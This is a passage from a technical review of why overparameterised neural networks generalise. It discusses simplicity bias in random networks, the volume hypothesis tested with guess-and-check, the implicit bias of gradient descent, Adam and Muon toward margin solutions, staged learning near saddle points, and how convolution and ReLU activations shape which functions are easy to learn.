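Researchers could not tell from the correlation between simplicity and probability whether the bias causes good generalisation, because they usually had no way to change the bias without changing the rest of the network. Mingard and colleagues found a way to do this in networks with the tanh activation function, by varying the spread $\sigma_w$ of the random weights. When the spread is small, similar inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers, which physicists call an ordered regime. When the spread is large, the regime is chaotic, so small differences between inputs grow, and the network favours simple functions less.

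They compared spreads of 1 and 8 in networks with ten layers of 40 units, training on 64 of the 128 inputs and testing on the other 64. As the no-free-lunch count implies, a learner that picks uniformly among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit such a training set does no better than chance. On simple targets, the network with a spread of 1 had much lower error than the chaotic network, which had a spread of 8. The first typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the chaotic network typically learned more complex ones. On very complex targets, both did badly.

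The chaotic network still had a strong simplicity bias. Its simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. This was not enough because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. The network with a spread of 1 came close to this. If the probability falls only as $2^{-0.8K}$, the total probability of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^{0.2K}$. Functions of complexity 120 are then together about a million times as probable as those of complexity 20, even though each one is far less probable.

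In another experiment, they discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity limit. Raising the limit beyond the target's complexity steadily increased the uniform learner's error. It hardly changed the error of the network with a spread of 1, whose preference bias was strong enough to make the restriction bias unnecessary.

Networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also generalised worse as the spread increased. Randomising a quarter or half of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the more biased network. The image results are weaker evidence than the seven-bit ones. The spread sets both the prior and the starting point for SGD, so a large spread might hurt generalisation by disrupting training. That is unlikely to be the main cause in the seven-bit case, because the Bayesian prediction succeeded there, but Mingard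 and colleagues could not calculate the likelihood for the image problems because they were too large.

They say their results explain why networks with so much capacity generalise at all, but they leave open what makes one good network better than another. They also say SGD may add useful biases of its own.

### The volume hypothesis

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more radical view, the volume hypothesis, which holds that weight settings that fit the training data and generalise well fill much more of weight space than those that fit it but generalise badly. An optimiser would then find good solutions because it is more likely to reach them. An earlier paper, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, had reported evidence consistent with this view. An image network generalised far better than a linear model when trained with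 any of thirteen methods, eleven of which were gradient methods.

To test the hypothesis, Chiang and colleagues used guess-and-check, which draws all the weights at random and repeats until the network fits the training data. Its only bias is towards functions that occupy more volume in weight space.

Guess-and-check can generalise for a reason similar to the one behind the finite-class bound. Suppose each guess has probability $p$ of computing the target function. The target fits any correctly labelled data, so on average the search ends after at most $1/p$ guesses. The $n$ examples therefore only need to rule out about $1/p$ wrong functions, and the expected error is at most on the order of $\ln(1/p)/n$. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) make this argument in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* and conclude that the volume hypothesis is best seen as a consequence of simplicity bias. Whether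 a solution generalises depends on the target as well as the training set. If the target is complex, $p$ is tiny and the solutions that generalise fill very little of the parameter space.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a version of this for deep networks with continuous weights. Their learner draws weights uniformly from all settings, within a fixed range, that fit the data to a given precision. Suppose the network has $D$ layers of $W$ units, and a smaller one with $d$ layers of $w$ units would be enough to compute the target. Then with high probability the learner misses the target by more than the chosen precision on a share of new inputs of at most about

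$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

For example, suppose each layer has 1,000 units but only ten of them contribute to the output. Only the roughly 10,000 weights that lead into those ten must have particular values, and the other 990,000 in the layer can take any value. The factor $d$ accounts for the precision the 10,000 weights need, since small errors can build up from layer to layer. A bound based on the network's full capacity would grow at least in proportion to the total number of weights, which is a million per layer.

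Madhow and Wang also let an adversary corrupt some of the labels, which the learner must then fit. If a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is corrupted, the bound on the error is roughly $W\epsilon$ at best. For a network of width $W = 1{,}000$, this bound is informative only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

### Guess-and-check against SGD

Chiang and colleagues reported that with few training examples, guess-and-check and other gradient-free methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and attributed the similar accuracy to how the earlier study had initialized SGD.

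They trained small convolutional networks to tell zeros from sevens, using 16 MNIST images, and from each method collected 2,000 networks that fitted all 16. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess-and-check 82.8%. With a standard, smaller starting scale, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check's accuracy did not change.

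The scale of the weights does not affect guess-and-check because these networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the outputs but leaves the predicted class unchanged. SGD does depend on the scale, because large weights give large outputs, which make the loss and gradients close to zero as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly. Training then nearly stops, with the boundary between the classes still close to some of the training images.

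Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fitted the training data perfectly. In almost every case, further training improved accuracy on new images. Solutions as good as SGD's must therefore fill only a small part of the space of perfect fits, contrary to the volume hypothesis. Widening the networks helped SGD but barely helped guess-and-check, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from the optimiser. Extra depth made guess-and-check worse and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged.

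These results all come from problems with two classes and at most 32 training examples. A classifier that guesses at random matches 32 labels about once in four billion tries, and each additional example doubles the expected number of tries, so guess-and-check cannot handle many more examples.

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used methods from physics to get past this limit. They treated each weight as a particle that moves along a line and estimated entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test performance. Their networks had up to a million parameters. At low training loss, the states that fill the most volume generally did better on new data than those SGD reached, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one example it vanished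 once the network was wide enough. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, a follow-up on grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data, suggests that the optimiser can even hinder generalisation. It compares gradient methods to cooling a liquid so fast that it gets stuck in a poor arrangement.

### Measuring the volume at larger sample sizes

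Pakman and colleagues noticed that the two sets of experiments used very different amounts of data, and they studied the range in between. They used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so that volume becomes a matter of counting. The density of states $g(A,Q)$ is the number of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. Nobody can check all $2^{75{,}958}$ settings of even their smallest network, so they estimated $g$ with the Wang-Landau algorithm, a random walk through weight space:

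1. Flip a few weights, typically three to nine, and measure the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
2. Accept the change with probability $\min\big(1,\ g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$, using the current estimate of $g$.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by a factor greater than 1, so that the walk becomes less likely to return there.
4. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace the factor with its square root and continue until it is almost exactly 1.

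An unweighted random walk through the parameter settings would spend nearly all its time at the most common accuracies. The method therefore weights each pair of training and test accuracies by $1/g$, where $g$ is the estimated count of settings with that pair. If the walk then visits all pairs equally, the estimate must be proportional to the true count. Several walks ran in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy and exchanged settings, and the longest run took 645 hours. The peak of $g$ among settings with perfect training accuracy gives the test accuracy that guess-and-check would almost certainly reach.

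The base network has one convolutional layer and a hidden layer of 64 units. The deeper one adds a second convolutional layer (76,282 weights in all), and the wider one has 128 hidden units (151,862 weights). Pakman and colleagues used all ten classes of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Each cell in the table gives test accuracy in per cent for random solutions, gradient descent on the full training set, and SGD, in that order.

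| Dataset and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
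| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Averaged over the six rows, gradient descent's lead over random solutions falls from 27 percentage points with 30 examples to 14 with 300 and 11 with 600. The peak in the density also sharpens with more data, so random solutions differ less in how well they generalise. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the effect of volume appears as the data increase, which would explain why Peleg and Hein disagreed with Yang and colleagues.

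This reconciliation is plausible, but the table supports only part of it. The gap narrows mostly before 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, SGD's lead grows slightly in three of the six rows, though accuracy varies so much between runs that changes of a few points mean little. The gap must also narrow somewhat as all methods approach 100% accuracy. With 30 MNIST examples, random solutions make about 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 they make about twice as many. The optimiser's relative advantage therefore grows on MNIST, but it shrinks on Fashion-MNIST.

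Random solutions also never do better in the table, whereas Yang and colleagues found that they generally do. More data might close the remaining gap, but the two studies differ in other ways. Yang and colleagues grouped networks by training loss, and a low loss requires answers to be confident as well as correct. That requirement excludes many of the networks that guess-and-check accepts even though they barely fit the training data.

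### How much is left for the optimiser

A random guess between zeros and sevens is right half the time. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, a random network that fits 16 examples is right 82.8% of the time, and one trained with SGD is right 96.3% of the time. Most of the improvement over chance therefore needs no optimiser bias, but SGD still removes nearly four fifths of the remaining errors. For the base network on 600 MNIST images, random solutions raise accuracy from 10%, the chance level, to 75%, and gradient descent removes about half of the remaining errors. With only 30 images, the optimiser accounts for most of the improvement.

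So the parameter-function map can explain why networks that could fit almost anything generalise at all, at least on simple targets. But it does not predict their accuracy well enough for us to ignore the optimiser.

These proportions may not carry over to large models. Pakman and colleagues chose binary weights and moderate sizes to make the counting possible, and do not claim to model large-scale training. Their networks have about a hundred thousand weights, compared with billions in language models. Gradient methods also have to keep a continuous copy of each binary weight and round it, so the figures for gradient descent might differ in an ordinary network. More fundamentally, a language model does not usually fit its training text perfectly, so there is no set of perfect fits to draw from at random. Yang and colleagues instead measured how much volume belongs to each function at the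 same training loss, but nobody has done this for a large language model. For such models, evidence about the optimiser's contribution has to come from studying the optimiser itself.

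## Which solution the optimiser converges to

A theorem about optimiser convergence can be used to identify which of the functions that fit a given training set the learner will converge to, and so to predict how it will label a new case. The prediction is exact for simple linear models and becomes less precise as the models get closer to the networks people actually train.

### The smallest solution

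Suppose a linear model outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example is the input (1, 2) with target 5. Every pair of weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fits perfectly, including (5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (1, 2). For the new input (2, 1), these three pairs predict 10, 2.5 and 4.

Gradient descent on half the squared error moves the weights along the gradient

$$(w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)\,(1, 2),$$

so every step adds some multiple of (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), the weights are always a multiple of (1, 2), and the only multiple that fits the data is (1, 2) itself. With a step size of 0.1, each step halves the remaining error, and the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), and so on towards (1, 2).

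The general proof has the same two parts. Write the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the targets as a vector $y$. The gradient of $\tfrac12\lVert Xw - y\rVert^2$ is $X^\top(Xw - y)$, which is a combination of the training inputs. Gradient descent from zero therefore only ever reaches combinations of the training inputs. If a perfect fit exists and the steps are small enough, it converges to a combination $\hat w$ with $X\hat w = y$. Any other perfect fit is $\hat w + v$ with $Xv = 0$, which means that $v$ is perpendicular to every training input, and hence to $\hat w$. By Pythagoras,

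$$\lVert \hat w + v\rVert^2 = \lVert \hat w\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2 > \lVert \hat w\rVert^2 ,$$

so $\hat w$ has the smallest norm of all the perfect fits. In the example, the squared weights sum to 5 for (1, 2), 6.25 for (0, 2.5) and 25 for (5, 0).

This theorem predicts which solution gradient descent reaches, because it rules out all the others. It also explains the result, because changing the process changes the solution. Gradient descent reaches the perfect fit nearest its starting point, so if it starts at (5, 0), where the error is already zero, it stays there. Momentum and random batches make no difference here, because they too only add multiples of training inputs. But the proof doesn't make (1, 2) more likely to be correct, and if the true rule ignores the second input, the correct answer is (5, 0).

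### The widest margin

Classifiers are usually trained on the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-u})$, where $u = y\,w^\top x$ and the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The classifier is right when $u$ is positive, but the loss is above zero for every finite $u$. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent can keep reducing the loss forever by making the weights larger. The weights never converge, so we study their direction, which alone determines the predicted class.

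Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. After $t$ steps, the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_n w^\top x_n \ge 1 \text{ for every } n,$$

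where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The reason is that each example's pull on the weights shrinks like $e^{-u}$. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary pull exponentially harder than the rest, so the direction ends up as a combination of those examples alone. If one of them is closer than the others, it dominates until it has caught up.

This result depends on the loss but, unlike the squared-error result, not on the starting weights. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (2018) showed that gradient descent also reaches the maximum-margin classifier for many losses that are not exactly exponential, but not for losses that fall like a power of $u$, such as $1/u$, or more slowly.

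The direction converges extremely slowly. The training loss falls like $1/t$, but the distance between the current direction and the final one falls like $1/\log t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss a thousandfold but only halves that distance.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Take ten training examples labelled +1, nine at (2, 0) and one at (0, 1), and use the exponential loss $e^{-u}$, which leads to the same limiting direction as the logistic loss. For very small steps starting from zero, the training equations have the exact solution $w_1 = \tfrac12\ln(1+36t)$ and $w_2 = \ln(1+t)$, where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. The maximum-margin solution is (½, 1), so the ratio $w_2/w_1$ approaches 2. The last column of the table gives the predicted class of a new input, (3, −2). The prediction is +1 whenever the ratio is below 1.5.

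| $t$ | Training loss | $w_2/w_1$ | Class of (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.38 | +1 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 1.13 | +1 |
| 10,000 | 0.00012 | 1.44 | +1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000012 | 1.59 | −1 |
| $10^{12}$ | about $10^{-12}$ | 1.77 | −1 |
| Limit | 0 | 2 | −1 |

Training error is zero from the first step. After 10,000 steps the loss is tiny, but the classifier still disagrees with the limiting classifier about the new input. Early in training, all ten examples contribute about equally to the gradient, so the nine copies dominate. The theorem describes a much later stage, when only the distance to the boundary matters.

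Soudry and colleagues use the slow rate to explain why continuing to train can help after the training error has reached zero. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between passes 50 and 4,000, its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, even though its loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. According to the theory, the loss rises because the growing weights make the network more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones.

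The falling held-out error is weaker evidence for the theory. It had already reached 9.1% by pass 400, and until then the network was still learning to fit its training images, with its training error falling from 4% to 0.07%. The other 3,600 passes lowered the held-out error by only 0.2 percentage points. Nacson and colleagues proved that increasing the step size to compensate for the vanishing gradients can improve the convergence rate for linear models to $\log t/\sqrt t$, so the slowness depends partly on the training method.

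### Margins in deeper networks

Part of the margin result extends to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^L$ for some fixed $L$. ReLU networks of depth $L$ without bias terms are an example. Gronich and Vardi (2026) recount the two main results in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*. Lyu and Li showed in 2019 that any direction that gradient descent approaches is a stationary point of the margin problem, and Ji and Telgarsky showed in 2020 that the direction converges for a broad class of these networks.

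The margin problem here is to find the smallest weights for which every training example has $u \ge 1$. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions that any optimum must satisfy, but it need not be even a local optimum. An example is a network that outputs $u_1v_1x_1 + u_2v_2x_2$, trained on the single input (1, 2) with label +1. The smallest weights that give an output of 1 use only the second term, with $u_2 = v_2 \approx 0.71$, and their squares sum to 1. But the gradient for $u_2$ is proportional to $v_2$, and the gradient for $v_2$ is proportional to $u_2$, so if both start at zero they stay there. Gradient descent then converges in direction to a stationary point that uses only the first term, where the squared weights must sum to 2 to give an output of 1.

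The theorem concerns the size of the weights, which may not determine the function learned, because different functions may need equally small weights to achieve the same margin. Soudry and colleagues expect gradient descent to have additional biases that select among such solutions.

### A different optimiser, a different solution

Gradient descent takes the step that reduces the loss fastest for a given sum of squared changes to the weights. Other optimisers use a different measure of step size, which changes the solution they reach. Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of each gradient to choose the direction. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient. Starting from zero with very small steps, the three methods solve $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ as follows.

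| Optimiser | Solution | What is smallest | Output for (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | sum of squared weights | 4 |
| Sign descent | (5/3, 5/3) | largest absolute weight | 5 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | sum of absolute weights | 2.5 |

The model, the data and the training objective are the same in all three rows, so the differences in the outputs for (2, 1) must come from the optimiser.

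Adam, a standard optimiser for large networks, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, and Adam behaves like sign descent. Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, factors a running average of the gradient as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which are the strengths of the average's independent components. It then steps along $UV^\top$, which gives every component the same strength.

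Gronich and Vardi proved that on smooth homogeneous networks, Adam approaches a stationary point of the margin problem in which size is the largest absolute weight. For Muon, size is the largest singular value, or spectral norm, of any weight matrix. The proofs assume that the learning rate decays fast enough and that the direction of the weights converges. They also trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits in 2,048 MNIST images. Normalised gradient descent, Adam's close relative Signum, and Muon each reached the largest margin by its own measure of size.

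#### Adam and the learning-rate schedule

The assumption about the learning rate turned out to be essential. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, considered learning rates proportional to $t^{\alpha}$ in networks of depth $L$ and found three regimes:

- If $\alpha < \tfrac1L - 1$, Adam behaves like sign descent, as in the earlier result.
- If $\alpha$ lies between $\tfrac1L - 1$ and $\tfrac1L - \tfrac12$, it has the same bias, provided that the gradient's direction converges and no weight's share of the gradient vanishes.
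- If $\alpha > \tfrac1L - \tfrac12$, which includes a constant learning rate at any depth above 2, no single convex measure of size describes what Adam selects, even in deep linear networks.

In the last regime, the gradients shrink faster than Adam's running average of their squares decays. The large gradients from early training therefore continue to dominate the average, and the relative scaling of the weights' updates stops changing. Adam then acts like gradient descent with a separate, fixed learning rate for each weight. It approaches a stationary point of a margin problem in which each parameter's weighting depends on its gradients during the run. By varying only the starting weights, Gronich and Vardi made Adam converge to different directions on the same data.

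These proofs leave out the small constant that practical versions of Adam add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are small enough, this constant dominates the denominator, so in the limit Adam should behave like gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi saw this shift begin in three-layer networks trained for up to a million steps with the usual constant of $10^{-8}$. But the schedules still ranked in the order predicted by the theory without the constant, so for these networks that theory is a better guide than the theorem about the true limit.

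#### Muon as people run it

Muon has a similar problem. Computing $UV^\top$ exactly takes a lot of computation, so practical versions divide the gradient by its norm plus a small stabilising constant, typically $10^{-7}$, and apply a polynomial to the result five times. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that for linear classifiers this version converges to the ordinary maximum-margin solution, as gradient descent does. This happens because the constant dominates the denominator as the gradient vanishes, which makes the update proportional to the gradient.

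Wu and colleagues' smallest example is nearly the equation above. Its single training input is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, so the margin condition on the weights is $2W_{11} + W_{22} \ge 1$. Gradient descent gives a ratio $W_{11}/W_{22}$ of 2, and exact Muon gives 1. Practical Muon approaches 2. Removing the stabilising constant but keeping the five polynomial steps gives a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, which matches neither solution. They could recover the spectral bias by increasing the number of polynomial steps during training.

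This result covers linear models trained on all the data at once, when the gradients are small compared with the constant. A language model's training loss stays well above zero, so its gradients may never get that small, and the bias of exact Muon could be the better approximation for the whole run.

### Learning in stages

What a learner has learned after a finite number of steps depends on which patterns it fits first. Two-layer linear networks that start from small weights fit the strongest patterns first, and we can calculate how this happens.

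Suppose the correct function has two independent components, with strengths $s = 3$ and $s = 1$, and the inputs vary equally in all directions. The network represents each component by a product of two weights, $a = uv$, one from each layer. If $u$ and $v$ start out equal, gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a).$$

While $a$ is small, it grows exponentially at rate $2s$. If both products start at 0.001, then by $t = 2$ the network has learned 98% of the strong component and 5% of the weak one. It takes until $t = 5$ to learn 96% of the weak one. A single-layer model follows $da/dt = s - a$ instead, and by $t = 2$ it has learned 86% of each component. The data and the loss are the same in both cases, so the stages come from the second layer and the small starting weights.

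Stopping at $t = 2$ returns a function that contains almost nothing but the strong component, whereas in the limit the learner fits both. Stopping early improves the predictions if the weak component is noise, but if it is a real pattern, the learner misses it. The stopping time is therefore part of the learner's inductive bias. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives the general version for very small starting weights: each component is learned at a time inversely proportional to its strength, and between these times the network computes the best approximation that uses only the components learned so far.

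#### From saddle to saddle

Between switches the loss hardly changes, because the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) offer one account of these plateaus for several kinds of network in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They call a function simple if the architecture can express it with few units. A unit is a hidden neuron in an ordinary network, a kernel in a convolutional one and an attention head in a transformer layer.

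The argument combines three facts. First, the best solution for a narrow network is also a point of zero gradient in any wider network, for example when the extra units' weights are set to zero. This point is usually a saddle in the wider network. Second, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, so a wide network can keep behaving like a narrow one. Third, small starting weights can keep the network close to this narrow behaviour as it leaves a saddle, because some weights grow much faster than others.

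In linear networks, the data determine how fast each component grows. If the weights start at a small size $\epsilon$ and the two strongest components have strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$, then the second has reached a size of about $\epsilon^{1 - s_2/s_1}$ when the first is fully grown. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, that size is 0.03 if the second component is half as strong as the first. If it is 90% as strong, the size is 0.5, and there are no clear stages. In networks whose units are quadratic in their weights, a unit grows faster as it gets larger, so whichever unit happens to start out ahead grows first. Large starting weights can remove the plateaus between stages.

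Much less has been proved about deeper networks. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, analysed how such networks leave the first saddle, at zero. Along the fastest way out, the strongest component of the weights in layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as large as any other, which is a factor of 2 in layer 16. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), the saddle-to-saddle picture applies best to early training and to simple or low-dimensional problems, because noise and other high-dimensional effects blur the stages in larger ones.

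#### Stages in practice

In experiments, ordinary networks do learn simple patterns first. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites work by Kalimeris and colleagues in which a linear classifier accounted for most of a network's early improvement. According to the survey in *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study training dynamics, image networks first learn differences between the average images of each class, then correlations between pairs of pixels, and later more complex statistics. Early in training, language models learn which word tends to follow which.

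Alternatively, *Position* notes, networks may learn frequent patterns first, and the frequent patterns in natural data may tend to be the simple ones. The linear calculation can't separate the two explanations, because a component's strength reflects how much of the data it accounts for. Testing them separately would require data in which a complex pattern is common and a simple one is rare.

The order in which a network learns components also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient descent with an idealised Muon on linear networks. Because Muon gives every component of its update the same strength, the network learns them all at once and avoids the saddle points. Training is faster, but the network loses this simplicity bias and, according to the paper, may come to rely more on spurious features.

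### Does the limit explain good generalisation?

Some evidence counts against the margin as an explanation. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* reports an experiment by Shah and colleagues, who gave networks inputs with two informative coordinates. One coordinate separated the classes with a single threshold, while the other needed several. The networks relied on the first coordinate even when it had the smaller margin, which is predicted by learning in stages but not by a preference for wide margins among the inputs. The experiment doesn't refute the theorems for deep networks, however, because they concern margins relative to the size of the weights, and a function with several thresholds may need larger weights.

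Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, raised a more general objection. They studied stochastic convex optimisation, where each example defines a convex loss function of the weights. If SGD uses each of $T$ examples once and returns the average of its weights over all steps, a standard theorem shows that its expected true loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at most $B\rho/\sqrt T$, where $B$ limits the size of the weights and $\rho$ the size of the gradients. SGD therefore generalises in this setting, and we can ask whether it does so because it implicitly keeps some quantity $r(w)$ small.

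Their first construction is a single loss function of two weights. Every point $(\alpha, 1)$ with $\alpha \ge 0$ has zero loss, and the loss elsewhere is

$$f(w) = \tfrac12 \min_{\alpha \ge 0}\ (w - v_\alpha)^\top \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix} (w - v_\alpha), \qquad v_\alpha = (\alpha, 1).$$

The solution nearest to the starting point (0, 0) is (0, 1), but gradient descent with very small steps ends at about (0.19, 1). The gradient first pushes the weights both right and up, then only up, so nothing undoes the sideways movement. Dauber and colleagues could move the endpoint by changing the set of solutions. They used this to show that for any reasonable $r$, there is a problem on which SGD returns one solution even though another has a lower value of $r$ and no higher training loss.

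A second construction covers the case where $r$ may depend on the problem. The weights form many pairs, and each example pushes a few pairs towards one of two points, chosen at random. Both points have the same loss. SGD therefore ends up at something like a random corner of a high-dimensional cube, and which corner depends on the sample. For any $r$, even one fitted to this problem, there is at least a one-in-ten chance that a great many other solutions do as well as SGD's on both training loss and $r$. This set of solutions is so large that, on some other convex problem, a learner free to pick any member could fit all its data and still have a high true loss. So knowing that SGD keeps $r$ small would not be enough to conclude that it generalises.

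The second construction needs as many weights as examples, up to a constant factor. When there are far fewer weights than examples, uniform convergence guarantees that any solution of limited size generalises. Dauber and colleagues also accept that some implicit bias always exists, and that a suitable $r$, together with the structure of a particular problem, could explain why SGD does well on it.

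That last concession is important because the no-free-lunch theorem already implies that no bias can explain success without some assumption about the problem. SGD itself is safe on every convex problem its guarantee covers, which includes all of those considered here, although the theorem may make this standard seem too strict for a set of solutions. The guarantee holds because each example is new when SGD uses it, so every step follows the gradient of the true loss on average. This explains good generalisation without appealing to a preference among perfect fits, but it stops applying once training makes repeated passes over the same examples, as is usual for image classifiers.

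SGD's choice of solution can still be explained in these constructions. Anyone who knows the starting point, the step size and the order of the examples can calculate which corner of the cube SGD will reach, and why. But the choice can't be described as minimising a single quantity. Adam with a constant learning rate is a milder case, since such a quantity exists but depends on the run, and can be identified only after following the run for a while.

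## How architecture decides which patterns are easy

A network's architecture is the fixed plan of how its units connect and what each unit computes. It determines which functions a large share of the possible weight settings produce. Convolution, ReLU units and attention each favour different functions. Researchers understand the effect of convolution in image generators well enough to predict individual pictures that the generators produce.

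### Convolution: small windows and shared weights

Suppose a network is trained to tell crosses from circles, and in every training image the shape is in the left half and the right half is black (all zeros). In a fully connected network, each first-layer unit has a separate weight for every pixel. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the pixel's value, so the weights for the right half stay at their random starting values. The trained network's label for a cross on the right therefore depends partly on those random values.

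In a convolutional network, each unit takes its input from a small window, say three pixels by three, and the units at all positions use the same nine weights. If the network then averages over positions, a cross on the right of the image gives the same output as a cross on the left, apart from effects at the image's edge. A network without this structure can also fit the training images perfectly, but the architecture alone makes the two networks generalise differently.

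Limiting each unit to a small window of the input is called locality. Using the same weights in every window makes the layer translation equivariant, so shifting the input shifts the layer's output by the same amount. A fully connected layer from 1,024 pixels to 1,024 units has 1,048,576 weights. Limiting each unit to a nine-pixel window reduces this to 9,216, and sharing the weights reduces it to 9.

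Theorists have tried to separate the two effects. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) constructs problems with local structure that convolutional networks learn efficiently by gradient descent but are hard for fully connected networks of any reasonable size. *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (Behboodi and Cesa, 2024) bounds the number of examples that small networks need. Locality lowers this number but somewhat limits what the network can express. Some ways of sharing weights without equivariance give similar bounds to equivariant sharing, so needing fewer examples does not show that the symmetry is responsible.

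### ReLU units: slowly varying functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues found that random weights usually give simple functions, but they studied ReLU networks. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, asked whether the same holds for other designs. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a regular grid of inputs between −1 and 1, and decomposed the resulting function into waves. If $\tilde f(k)$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $k$, the function's complexity is the average frequency

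$$C(f) = \frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde f(k)}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)} .$$

A function with equal amounts of frequencies 1 and 9 scores 5.

ReLU networks scored low on complexity at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply as the networks got deeper or the weights larger. Width made no difference. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard size, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying signals together raised complexity.

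The effect of weight size depends on the activation function. Since $\text{ReLU}(10x) = 10\,\text{ReLU}(x)$, larger weights stretch a ReLU unit's output without adding wiggles. But $\sin(10x)$ oscillates ten times as fast as $\sin x$, and $\tanh(10x)$ is close to a sudden jump. The waves that make up a jump weaken only as $1/k$ with frequency $k$, while those that make up a kink, the sharpest feature a ReLU unit can produce, weaken as $1/k^2$. This is why Mingard and colleagues could weaken the simplicity bias of tanh networks by enlarging their weights.

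Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its weights are the strengths of the waves that add up to its output. With random weights, its functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it is practically useless on new data. Chiang and colleagues had found that guess-and-check generalises well, but it did not when Teney and colleagues used it with this network. Good solutions therefore fill a large share of weight space only if the architecture makes simple functions fill a large share of it.

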